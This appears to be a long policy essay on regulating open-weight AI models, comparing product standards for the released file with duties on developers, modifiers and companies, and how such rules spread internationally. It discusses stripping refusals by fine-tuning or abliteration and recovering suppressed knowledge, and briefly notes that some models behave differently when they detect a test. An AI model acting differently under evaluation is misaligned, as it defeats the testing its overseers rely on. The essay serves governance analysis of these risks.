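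In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that safety often isn't a "model property" because it depends on the systems and processes around the model. They imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks non-public data on biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some of that data. Neither is very dangerous alone, but somebody could use them together. If both were open-weight, testing each file separately would not reveal the risk.

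The best reply is that the developer of an open-weight model doesn't build the surrounding system and can't supervise whoever does. The developer can only affect how dangerous the file would be in the worst system a stranger might build. Testers can imitate such a system by giving the model good software, web access and other public models to work with, but they can't include models that nobody has released yet.

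A developer of open models supports the claim that regulators should look at what people can make the file do. The Chinese company Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. Under the framework, a developer can assess a hosted model as it intends to run it, with the safeguards on, but should assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight one. The framework describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. The strongest group matters most because everyone else can download what it makes.

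But a dangerous ability doesn't always lead to harm. A model that finds flaws in old software becomes less dangerous once programmers have repaired them, and it adds little danger if people can already download a better one. One way to account for this, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, is to assess a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues go further and make the limit depend on how well society can withstand an attack. A regulator can build such comparisons into a product standard, but whether a file meets the standard then depends on outside conditions as well as on the file.

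The hardest claim to defend is that testers can measure what people can make the file do. They can only try some attacks, and a result holds only for attackers with a certain budget. It also gets out of date as computing gets cheaper and people publish better tools. Suppose that a safeguard costs $C_0$ to remove today and that the cost halves every $h$ years. After $t$ years it costs

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

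If the cost of removing a safeguard halves every year, a safeguard must cost $160,000 to remove today to still cost $10,000 to remove in four years. The halving time is an assumption, and a new method could cut the cost suddenly, as abliteration did for refusals.

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by giving no credit for refusals. Testers would remove them first and then measure what the model can do. The standard would limit dangerous ability, so a model that lacked it would pass even if its refusals were ineffective. The budget would still matter because attackers could teach the model what it lacked, but that would take much more work than removing refusals. OpenAI used roughly this approach for gpt-oss.

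Unlike paint, some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Tse and colleagues point out that this makes testing before release harder. Access to the weights helps, because testers can train the model to comply and examine its internal activity instead of relying on its answers to questions.

Courts could judge the file without any official test. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that liability for defective products would make companies invest in safety, because commercial distributors of open models would have to pay for foreseeable harm. But liability applies only after the harm has occurred, and no company could pay for an epidemic. There is also no precedent for how courts would treat a developer whose open model enabled a large attack, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026).

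### The case for duties on the developer

Supporters of process rules can point out that no known method makes safeguards last in a file that anyone can change. A standard requiring lasting safeguards would therefore either effectively ban capable open models or force regulators to test so leniently that a pass meant little. The choices that most affect safety come before release, and an auditor can examine them.

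The failure of the defences doesn't necessarily favour process rules, though. If nobody can make a dangerous model safe to publish, one could conclude that nobody should publish it, however carefully its developer worked, and that would be a strict product rule. The failure supports process rules only if one also thinks the benefits of open models justify some risk. Pretraining data filtering is a partial exception to the failure, since it has held up much better than the defences added to finished models, at least for biology.

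The claim about timing is stronger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that because a release is irreversible, everything the developer does beforehand matters more. Before release, the developer chooses the training data, can run a worst-case fine-tuning test and decides whether to publish. The developer also decides how large a model to train, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens with size. A developer who waits until the model is finished to think about open release has already made some of the most important decisions.

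Events after release, such as new attacks and other people's modifications, also matter, but neither process rules for the developer nor a product standard applied at release can do much about them.

An auditor can check most of the earlier choices by reading records, questioning staff and repeating some of the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with known dangerous properties would give developers an incentive not to investigate. A duty to run particular tests reduces that incentive, because failing to run them is a breach.

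One objection to treating safety as a developer's duty is that a developer can filter its data, test thoroughly, record everything and still publish a model that helps somebody kill people. Under a rule that covers only process, the developer has done nothing wrong. Supporters might reply that the law often accepts this, as when a surgeon operates competently and the patient dies. But a failed operation usually harms one patient, who agreed to have it.

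A developer can also pass an audit by keeping good records, even if its product is unsafe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models before use, describes a case from 1937. The American drug company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped 633 crates of it without testing whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. An auditor who had checked only whether Massengill ran its tests and kept good records might well have been satisfied.

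AI developers also mostly choose their own tests and limits. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The paper also says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The obvious remedy is to specify the result a developer's process must achieve, such as a limit on what the model can do after a serious attack, but that would again be a product standard, with the same measurement problems.

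*Certified Safe* deliberately combines the two. It proposes a process based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before a very large training run, a developer would need permission and would have to describe the model, the security measures and the expected abilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal use, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would then set conditions for using the model. All of this could work for an open-weight model except the last step, because people who download the model needn't follow the conditions.

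### A rule on filtering

A law could require developers to exclude certain biology material from a published model's training data. This would be a product-related process rule, because an inspector could detect the effect of the filtering in the released file.

Such a rule works much better for virology than for hacking, as Moonshot's attempt with K3.1 Pro showed. It would also do little to control how a model behaves, or to limit a model that can look up the answer.

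The law could require developers to filter training data, or it could require a result and leave the method to them. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available but say that researchers still don't know which training material leads to which abilities. A prescribed filter might therefore remove harmless material and still miss some that leads to dangerous abilities. If the law required only that the model lack certain knowledge and be slow to regain it, a developer could use a filter, removable modules or a method not yet invented. But this is really a product rule, and the regulator would have to decide what resources to assume an attacker has.

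### A duty at the moment of release

Another approach regulates the decision to publish. Before releasing the weights, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable even if others modified them. Özcan and colleagues argue that release decisions should depend on concrete, testable safety criteria, and that developers should defer release if a model can't meet them.

Tse and colleagues divide the results into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable for both the original model and maliciously altered versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by letting approved researchers use the model first. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

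Z.ai says it staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the risk of misuse. Approved security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and other people then got access through a hosted service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, which gave it time to find problems while it could still fix them. Z.ai isn't a neutral judge of its guidelines or its release, since it wrote the guidelines and cites the release as their example, but other developers could copy the sequence at little expense.

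The release duty is a process rule because it applies to a decision, but the developer has to justify that decision with evidence about the product. This avoids some weaknesses of pure process rules and pure product rules. Good records wouldn't excuse a dangerous file, and the developer would have to consider attacks that a simple test of the file's behaviour would miss. It is hard to decide who should judge the evidence. If the developer does, it has a commercial reason to find the risk acceptable. If the government does, it gains the power to stop publication, which in the United States may face the free-speech objections to licensing.

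A release duty also does nothing about theft or about what a company does with a model it never publishes. Those need separate rules.

### Rules that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their example rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to disclose its tests and any dangerous abilities it found, appoint a chief risk officer, or undergo much stricter supervision.

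People who favor placing the duty on developers have two main complaints about laws that apply to models above a compute threshold. First, they argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a fairly small model released in 2024, was better at mathematics and programming than many larger ones, partly because it spent longer working on each question. Second, they argue that lawyers would have to decide what counts as a new model, which would be difficult because developers constantly fine-tune and combine models. A company wouldn't need to settle that question if it had to report regularly on everything it was training, storing or running.

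Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that AI companies are more like banks than drug companies. A drug company can't usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its own operations, so governments supervise the bank.

Treating safety as a duty on the developer seems right for hosted models but only half right for open-weight ones. Before release, the developer's security and testing affect the risk every day, as a bank's operations do. After release, nothing the developer does can make existing copies more dangerous, so a published model is more like a pill that has already shipped. The difference is that strangers can alter the model and pass it on, and supervising the developer does little to stop them.

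A spending threshold would also miss small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Many of these models would probably be open-weight. Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, and few companies are large enough to try it.

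### Duties on people who modify models

A law could also apply to whoever alters the file. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares duties on those who modify a model, duties on the original developer, and a lighter approach that relies on guidance and existing liability law.

The original developer of a hosted model could vet people who want to fine-tune it, limit how much training they do and cut off anyone who uses dangerous data. Williams and colleagues recognise that many such duties would be impractical for open models. The developer of an open model could still test how modifications might increase the risk, leave a safety margin for that increase and tell people which changes to avoid.

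One proposal would cover some people who modify a model that the law already regulates. It would apply to anyone who knowingly makes a significant change to the model's safeguards, or who has another reason to believe that their changes have created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that the altered model is still safe enough or that they have dealt with the risk. The authorities could make an exception if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards.

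This would cover attacks that use too little computing power to cross the EU's one-third threshold, because it depends on what the modifier did and knew. It might not cover a company that weakened refusals by accident. In practice, it would also miss anonymous hobbyists, since people who publish models with the refusals removed are unlikely to register. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers later if there is enough evidence of harm. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm caused by a modified model.

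Duties on modifiers alone could even make models less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a developer that brings a model to safety level $\beta_0$ and a specialist company that raises it to $\beta_1$. Customers pay more for a safer model, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose that they split it equally and that their profits are

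$$U_{\text{dev}} = 2\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{spec}} = 2\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

With no regulation, each company does best by contributing 1, so the final safety level is 2 and each earns 3. Suppose the law requires the specialist to reach at least 1.9. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist can still make a profit of 0.19 by contributing the full 1.9 itself, and the developer's profit rises to 3.8. The final safety level falls from 2 to 1.9. Laufer and colleagues find that safety falls in this way under a wide range of conditions, and that suitable standards for both companies can avoid it.

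The result is a good reason not to leave safety entirely to hospitals or banks that adapt a model. It is much less relevant to tampering, because this version of the analysis assumes that the specialist can only add safety. Many developers of open-weight models also get no share of what others earn from them.

### Two files that behave alike

Suppose two published models have the same general ability, get the same scores on every ordinary test, and give no useful help with dangerous virology. One developer filtered the subject out of the training data, while the other trained its model on everything and then suppressed the subject.

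Both files would pass a rule on behaviour at release, and passing both is a mistake if attackers can restore the suppressed knowledge in an afternoon. Both may also satisfy a general duty to take care, since the developer that suppressed the subject might have spent more money and kept better records than the other developer. A rule on the company requires tests and disclosure but doesn't by itself determine which file may be released. A duty on modifiers has no effect until someone alters one of the files.

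Fine-tuning attacks can distinguish the files without any information about how the developers made them, whether a standard or a release duty requires the tests. Either rule would be right to treat the files differently because their risks differ. A law that ordered filtering would reach the same result for a less satisfactory reason, because it would judge the developer's method rather than the file's risk. It would also reject a model whose suppressed capabilities turned out to be just as hard to restore.

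Even a regulator who cares only about the released file should want to know how the developer made it. Testers can't try every attack, and the developer's method is evidence about the attacks they left out. If a model trained to suppress dangerous knowledge survives every attack the testers try, the product argument implies that the regulator should treat it the same as a model whose training data was filtered to exclude that knowledge. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to recover suppressed knowledge, which is a reason to trust the filtered model more, though not a guarantee that it is safer.

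If a user gives both the filtered model and the suppressed model a scientific paper on the subject, the filtered one may explain it well, while suppression might make the other fail. The suppressed model may therefore be safer against someone who has the documents but can't alter the weights, although the filtered one is safer against someone who fine-tunes the model and has no documents to give it while it runs.

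### One file that passes today and fails next year

A file that passes a thorough test this year could fail next year, with its weights unchanged, if somebody publishes an attack that needs far fewer resources or better software for running models on long tasks. Something similar happened to TAR within four months of its publication.

A product rule that applies only at release requires nothing further once the file has met the standard. A rule that applies continuously makes the file illegal to distribute if it later falls short, so hosting sites would have to remove it, but people would keep the copies they had downloaded. Nobody could collect those copies the way American officials collected a poisonous medicine in 1937, when they sent out nearly all the government's drug inspectors and chemists and recovered what was left.

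Regular testing works better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. If a hosted model failed, its operator could add a filter or switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't do this to copies people had already downloaded, so the result would mainly be a warning to other people.

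A warning that a published model has moved into the red zone can still help, but Tse and colleagues say the wider ecosystem has to respond. Hosting platforms can check who is using the model and look for misuse, while defenders can repair vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders. The original developer cannot carry out any of these duties alone.

A process rule gives an odd result here, because if the developer followed every procedure, nobody has broken a rule until somebody misuses the file. A company-based rule could require the developer to report the new attack and take account of it in the next model. Duties on modifiers would cover anyone who used the attack to make an unsafe copy, if the authorities could find them. A filtering rule would have helped only if the new attack worked by recovering suppressed knowledge.

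The release duty deals with the problem best because it can require a margin of safety in advance. A developer would have to consider how cheap attacks might become while people still use the model, and set the budget for its tests accordingly. Nobody can predict this accurately, and a large margin would block some releases that would have turned out harmless.

It may also matter less if a released file fails a safety test next year, because by then other public models may be more capable, so the old file adds little danger, or society may have better defences. A file that fails today could also become acceptable later, for instance after programmers have repaired the software flaws it can find. In that case it makes sense for the developer to wait, because publication can't be undone.

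### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made these questions urgent in Washington. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the US government was considering action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distilling American models. Companies responded with an open letter dated July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed a little later, but Anthropic did not.

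Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models increase competition, give customers more control and let many people find and repair weaknesses. It accepts that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but says a ban is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

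The signatories argue mainly against regulating openness as such, and they don't address whether safety should be a standard for the file or a duty on the developer. Waiting for demonstrated harm is poorly suited to a release that nobody can undo, unless harm demonstrated in a laboratory counts. If it does, their position is compatible with strict tests before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing,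 rather than be decided in advance".

Amodei's proposal places a duty on developers at release that includes a test of the product. Mishcon de Reya thinks a test based on capability is easier to justify in law than a rule based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable harm, not licences. But applying the same test to open and closed models is not straightforward. Suppose a model can help with a biological attack once its refusals are removed. It might pass if the company runs it on its own machines behind a good filter. The same model should fail as a public download if the testers account for tampering. If they don't, it might pass because of refusals that somebody will remove within days.

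Testers therefore have to choose between treating the two releases alike and holding them to the same level of risk. Tse and colleagues choose the same level of risk and accept that open models will face lower capability limits. Amodei doesn't settle the point in his statement, although he mentions removable modules as a promising way to make open models safer.

Critics are therefore partly right to fear that mandatory tests would in effect be a ban. A model with dangerous abilities might fail an honest test of an open release whatever current safeguards its developer used. But testing needn't prevent the release of a model without such abilities, as OpenAI showed when it tested gpt-oss and then published it. The effect of mandatory tests depends largely on where regulators set the limit and whether they publish it, since developers can't prepare for a test without knowing what counts as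 passing. ARI (2026) says that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

David Sacks objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and said that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than America's. The restaurant comparison is a fair answer to the claim that regulation kills competition, but it doesn't address the prediction of long queues. British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, but a proper worst-case test, with fine-tuning, would take longer.

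The other complaint is that testing protects the companies that are already ahead. Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, warned that mandatory tests could turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could afford. Amodei answers that smaller developers would be exempt and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that favour them. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but says that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The exemption would help a start-up with a modest model but not an open-weight developer near the frontier, which is the kind of competitor that threatens Anthropic's business. Anthropic has also never released an open-weight model, so a stricter test for open releases would place no direct burden on it. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to have somebody else design the test, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

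Techdirt argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, cracking down on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This applies the product argument consistently. But Amodei's main reason for the crackdown was to stop authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States, and testing a released file doesn't address that.

Amodei and the signatories also disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's argument mostly concerns hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. Amodei worries about biology, where an attacker might work quickly and a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, so they could both be right. He wants testing before release to answer such questions, but a test can only show what a model is able to do. Whether defenders would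 benefit more depends on how fast they can act, which nobody can learn from the file.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. An American test could stop American companies from using K3, but he points out that bad actors are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses".

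## How the classification affects the spread of safety standards

People anywhere can download a published model, so a country that regulates only its own developers gets little protection from open models. It needs foreign developers to follow its rules too. Researchers who study how rules on cars, chemicals and food spread between countries through trade generally expect product rules to spread more easily than process rules. Open-weight models fit this theory only in part, because people can download them without a purchase or a customs check.

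### The California effect

California has long set stricter limits on car exhaust than most American states, and it has too many drivers for carmakers to ignore. A company that wants to sell cars there has to design cleaner ones. It usually prefers to sell the same car everywhere, because two designs cost more than one. It may even ask its home government to adopt the strict limit, so that competitors who never sold cars in California bear the same cost. The American political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995.

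Competition can also weaken rules. American companies can register in any state and do business in all the others, so states relaxed their company law to compete for registration fees, and Delaware was the most successful. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, treat this "Delaware effect" as the opposite of the "California effect".

Strict rules appear most likely to spread to other countries when they apply to products, when the country that sets them has a larger market and much stricter rules than its trading partners, and when complying costs little compared with the value of selling there. A European ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps led Canada, and to a lesser extent the United States, to tighten trapping rules. A European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle didn't change American rules, because complying would have cost much more. The fur ban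 was a process rule, meaning it regulated how goods were produced, so process rules can also spread if a country with a large market is willing to refuse goods that break them.

### Why competition weakens process rules

Scharpf explains why process rules usually fare worse. Suppose one country makes its steel mills install filters that cut sulphur emissions. The steel costs more to make, but buyers can't tell it from steel made without filters and won't pay extra. Under the EU's internal free-trade rules, member states can't keep out harmless goods because of how a foreign factory made them. The mills with filters lose sales, which puts pressure on their government to relax the rule. A limit on what the steel contains would affect domestic and foreign mills alike.

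The contrast is weaker when buyers care how a product is made. After the outbreak of mad cow disease in Europe, many people wanted to know what farmers had fed their cattle, so strict rules on feed could help a farmer sell beef.

Buyers of AI may come to care about some of a developer's methods, but their demand is more likely to spread rules on authenticity and reliability than rules against misuse. A bank that runs an open model has good reason to want proof that nobody planted hidden behaviour in it. It has much less reason to pay for a guarantee that the model can't help a stranger make a virus, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

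The EU AI Act avoids part of Scharpf's problem. Its testing duties apply no matter where a company trained its model, so a French developer and a Chinese developer that offer powerful models in Europe both have to pay for the tests. But this protects the French developer from cheaper competition only if the EU can keep out models whose developers ignore the rules.

### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the EU's version of the California effect the Brussels effect. In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) gives five conditions for one jurisdiction's rule to become global. The jurisdiction needs a market too valuable for companies to give up, officials with the skill and power to enforce the rules, and a political preference for strict ones. It also needs to regulate something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay in Europe when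 the rules tighten, for example, while money can go to another financial centre. Finally, it must be impossible or not worth the expense for companies to treat each market differently.

Without the last condition, companies comply in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere. Suppose a strict rule adds $c$ to the cost of each unit, a company sells $q$ units in places with laxer rules, and treating the two markets separately costs $F$. The company saves money by following the strict rule everywhere if

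$$c\,q < F$$

Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet EU chemicals law, wherever it sold them. Film companies, by contrast, used region codes to sell different versions of DVDs in different parts of the world at little cost.

Sometimes companies can't treat jurisdictions separately. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001 even though American regulators had cleared it. The two American companies couldn't merge in the United States alone, so the European decision ended the deal worldwide.

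Bradford doesn't think the Brussels effect is limited to product rules. Rules on conduct, such as merger rules, can also spread if a company can't behave differently in different markets. Testing before an open release fits this well, because the developer publishes one file for the whole world and can't test it for only one market.

### What the evidence supports

Bradford relies mostly on individual cases, which show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, review broader research and find little support for a general race to the bottom. They expect product rules to become stricter if countries are allowed to keep out goods that don't meet their standards and companies gain more from a common standard than they would save under a lax one. Cars are a good example because getting a new model approved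 is expensive and carmakers want to do it only once. But governments often negotiate common rules while their companies compete, so it can be hard to tell whether negotiation or competition caused a change.

Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* tracked 17 environmental standards in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005. Governments tightened these standards far more often than they relaxed them.

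| Kind of standard | Changes | Tightened | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 569 | 550 (97%) | 19 |
| Process | 253 | 229 (91%) | 24 |
| No direct bearing on trade | 96 | 86 (90%) | 10 |

Sixteen of the 19 relaxed product standards reflected a new way of measuring car exhaust rather than a real loosening. Process standards rose almost as consistently as product standards, which counts against the simple theory.

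Trade doesn't seem to be the main reason standards rose. Countries that traded more weren't noticeably quicker to tighten their standards. EU members were quicker, at least for product standards, and countries that had joined more international environmental agreements tightened process standards more often. Holzinger and Sommerer conclude that harmonisation within the EU and cooperation between governments were the main causes.

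The figures count a country's first standard as a tightening, even if it was weak, and they cover laws rather than enforcement. They also can't show how strict the rules would have been without competition. A bigger problem with applying them to AI is that 19 of the 24 countries belonged to the EU by 2007. The EU can make binding rules for all its members, but the United States and China have no shared body that can do this.

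### One file for everyone

An open-weight model meets Bradford's last condition unusually well. If a developer trained one version for Europe and another for everywhere else, Europeans could download either. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro both with and without the hacking material, and if it had published both versions, removing the material would have protected nobody. A developer that wants to obey a strict rule on what a file contains therefore has to obey it worldwide.

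Carmakers usually build to the strict market's standard because they want to keep selling there. An open-weight developer with little business in that market may instead publish one file that ignores its rule. A single file makes a common standard more likely, but that standard could be the lax one.

Partial adoption of a safety standard also helps less than it does with cars. The air gets cleaner when nine carmakers out of ten build cleaner engines, but if even one developer in ten leaves dangerous virology in its published model, an attacker can download that model.

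Hosted models may become easier to divide by market. With removable modules like GRAM's, an operator could offer virology capabilities to approved customers in one country and withhold them in another at little extra cost. Bradford points out that companies have a reason to develop such technology when one market's rules would otherwise bind them everywhere.

### Exclusion without a border

Bradford's theory assumes that a regulator can shut out a company that doesn't comply. European officials can stop a shipment of toys at a port, but someone in Lyon can download a model that its developer never offered in Europe. If the official download page disappears, other people can post copies. European consumers stay where they are, as the theory requires, but the developer doesn't need European permission to reach them.

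A developer that loses free downloads may lose some publicity but no sales, so losing paying customers matters more. Bradford notes that an EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but did influence Korean and Japanese ones. The EU's influence over Moonshot similarly depends on how much the company earns, or hopes to earn, from European customers.

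Those customers are much easier to regulate than people who run a model at home. A cloud company that hosts K3.1 Pro in Ireland has a bank account, an office and machines that an inspector can visit. A German insurer won't want to build its claims service on a model that the Commission has ordered off the market. Neither is likely to use the model to attack anyone, so denying them the model does little directly for safety. But if a developer changes its file to keep them as customers, criminals get the changed file too.

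A safety change made for a strict market protects people elsewhere only if it survives criminals' attempts to undo it. If the market's rules require refusals, a developer can add them, but somebody will probably remove them within days. If the rules require a model without dangerous knowledge of virology, people in countries without such rules also get some protection. Rules on dangerous knowledge in the file therefore do more good when they spread than rules on how the file behaves at release.

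The EU's Code of Practice doesn't yet specify how large an attack a released file must withstand, so the EU has no such standard to export and foreign developers have no European figure to design for. The duty to test could still spread, but two developers could both carry it out properly and release very different files.

### Licences that exclude a region

Some developers use their licences to stay out of strictly regulated markets. Meta's terms for Llama 4 give no rights in the model to EU residents or to companies with their main place of business there, though they may use products that others build with it. Meta had already applied this exclusion to the image-reading models in Llama 3.2. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea in its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, and forbids anyone to use the model's output there.

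These licence terms don't change the file. The model's weights work in any country, unlike a region-coded DVD, which wouldn't play in an ordinary machine from another region. A law-abiding European company will probably avoid a model whose licence excludes Europe, but a European who wants to misuse the model can ignore the licence.

A region-excluding licence lets a company treat two markets separately by adding a paragraph of legal text. In the formula above, $F$ is then close to zero, and the company has no financial reason to follow the strict rule anywhere. The EU partly addresses this, because a company that builds an excluded model into a product for the European market can become subject to the provider's duties. This discourages commercial use, but it puts the duties on a company that had no say in the training data or the decision to publish.

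If many developers excluded Europe, European businesses would lose access to the models while European criminals kept it. Businesses would then press the EU to relax its rules, which could lead to looser standards (the "Delaware effect") rather than the spread of strict ones (the "California effect").

### Why testing has to be global

Dario Amodei's view that mandatory testing must be global to work follows from how open models spread. Let $T_i$ be the date on which developer $i$ would publish a model with some dangerous ability. The public gets the ability on the earliest of these dates. If tests stop only the developers in a group $R$, they delay it by

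$$D = \min_{i \notin R} T_i - \min_i T_i$$

If an American company would publish a model's weights in March and a Chinese company would publish comparable weights in July, an American safety test that blocks the first release delays public access to such a model by four months. There is no delay if the Chinese company would publish first.

A national test can sometimes delay public access to a dangerous ability, but preventing access indefinitely requires global testing. Because Chinese companies lead in open models, a test that bound only American developers would often cause no delay.

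Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. Vogel and Kagan describe a study in which the political scientist Beth Simmons compared rules on how much capital banks must hold with rules against money laundering. Other countries copied the leading financial centres' strict capital rules because the rules helped them attract money. They had no such reason to copy the laundering rules, since a lax country could gain business while others suffered from the crime. The leading centres therefore pushed for the laundering rules through international institutions.

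Safety rules for open models are more like money-laundering rules, because a lax country's developers may gain users while much of the harm happens abroad. But some of the harm would happen at home, so every government has a reason to test the models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI hacking technology. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

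Only a few countries have companies that can train a leading open model, so an agreement would need few signatures. But nearly all of those countries would have to sign, and their number will grow as training gets cheaper.

### Are developers converging?

Developers could also adopt a common standard without a law requiring it. The standard would count as a norm only if most developers followed it, expected one another to follow it and criticised those that didn't.

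There was little sign of a safety standard for open-weight models in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, grades leading companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies, all of which except Anthropic had published the weights of at least one model. The index recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the releases it listed, which came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China. The institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), published that July, had also recorded none in xAI's Grok 1 or a GLM model from Z.ai.

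This doesn't prove that the companies were indifferent, because nobody knows how to train refusals that last. The institute's list also includes gpt-oss, even though OpenAI filtered its data and ran a worst-case test. A norm is more likely to form around steps like these, which developers know how to take.

Some Chinese developers took more safety measures in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Z.ai for not publishing a safety framework. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 the following month and has since published its framework with Concordia AI. Moonshot, which the index doesn't cover, then cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's later training.

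OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot have each measured a model's dangerous abilities against a limit before publishing it. Their limits differ, so this practice is at most the beginning of a norm. OpenAI used its own "High" threshold, Moonshot wants to stay behind the best hosted models, and Z.ai's framework takes account of how well society could withstand an attack.

Other evidence points the opposite way. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if they approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These promises concerned conduct that customers couldn't see in the product, and competition seems to have weakened them, much as Scharpf's theory would suggest.

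The French company Mistral, which got the lowest score of the nine companies in the 2026 index, rejects the index's approach. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, and that businesses using its models can build in whatever controls they need. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral later released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter for text and images. Under this different norm, developers would offer safeguards and customers would decide whether to use them. That might work well for a bank, but it wouldn't constrain criminals, who won't install the filter.

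### Why Moonshot cut the hacking data

Moonshot's decision is some of the best evidence that safety practices are spreading, but it isn't clear why the company made it. If Moonshot was responding to a threat of sanctions, for example, it might stop once the threat passed.

Foreign pressure is a plausible factor. In July the American government was considering sanctions on Chinese developers, and British and American testers had just published their findings on K3's capabilities. A model with weaker hacking skills might have made sanctions less likely and reassured foreign customers.

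Chinese policy may have mattered too. The draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that China proposed them a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. By then Moonshot had presumably finished most of the training, so the published draft probably didn't prompt the cut. Officials might have told the company about their plans earlier.

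Moonshot may also have meant what it said about not advancing the most dangerous hacking abilities, and become worried as K3.1 Pro's scores rose.

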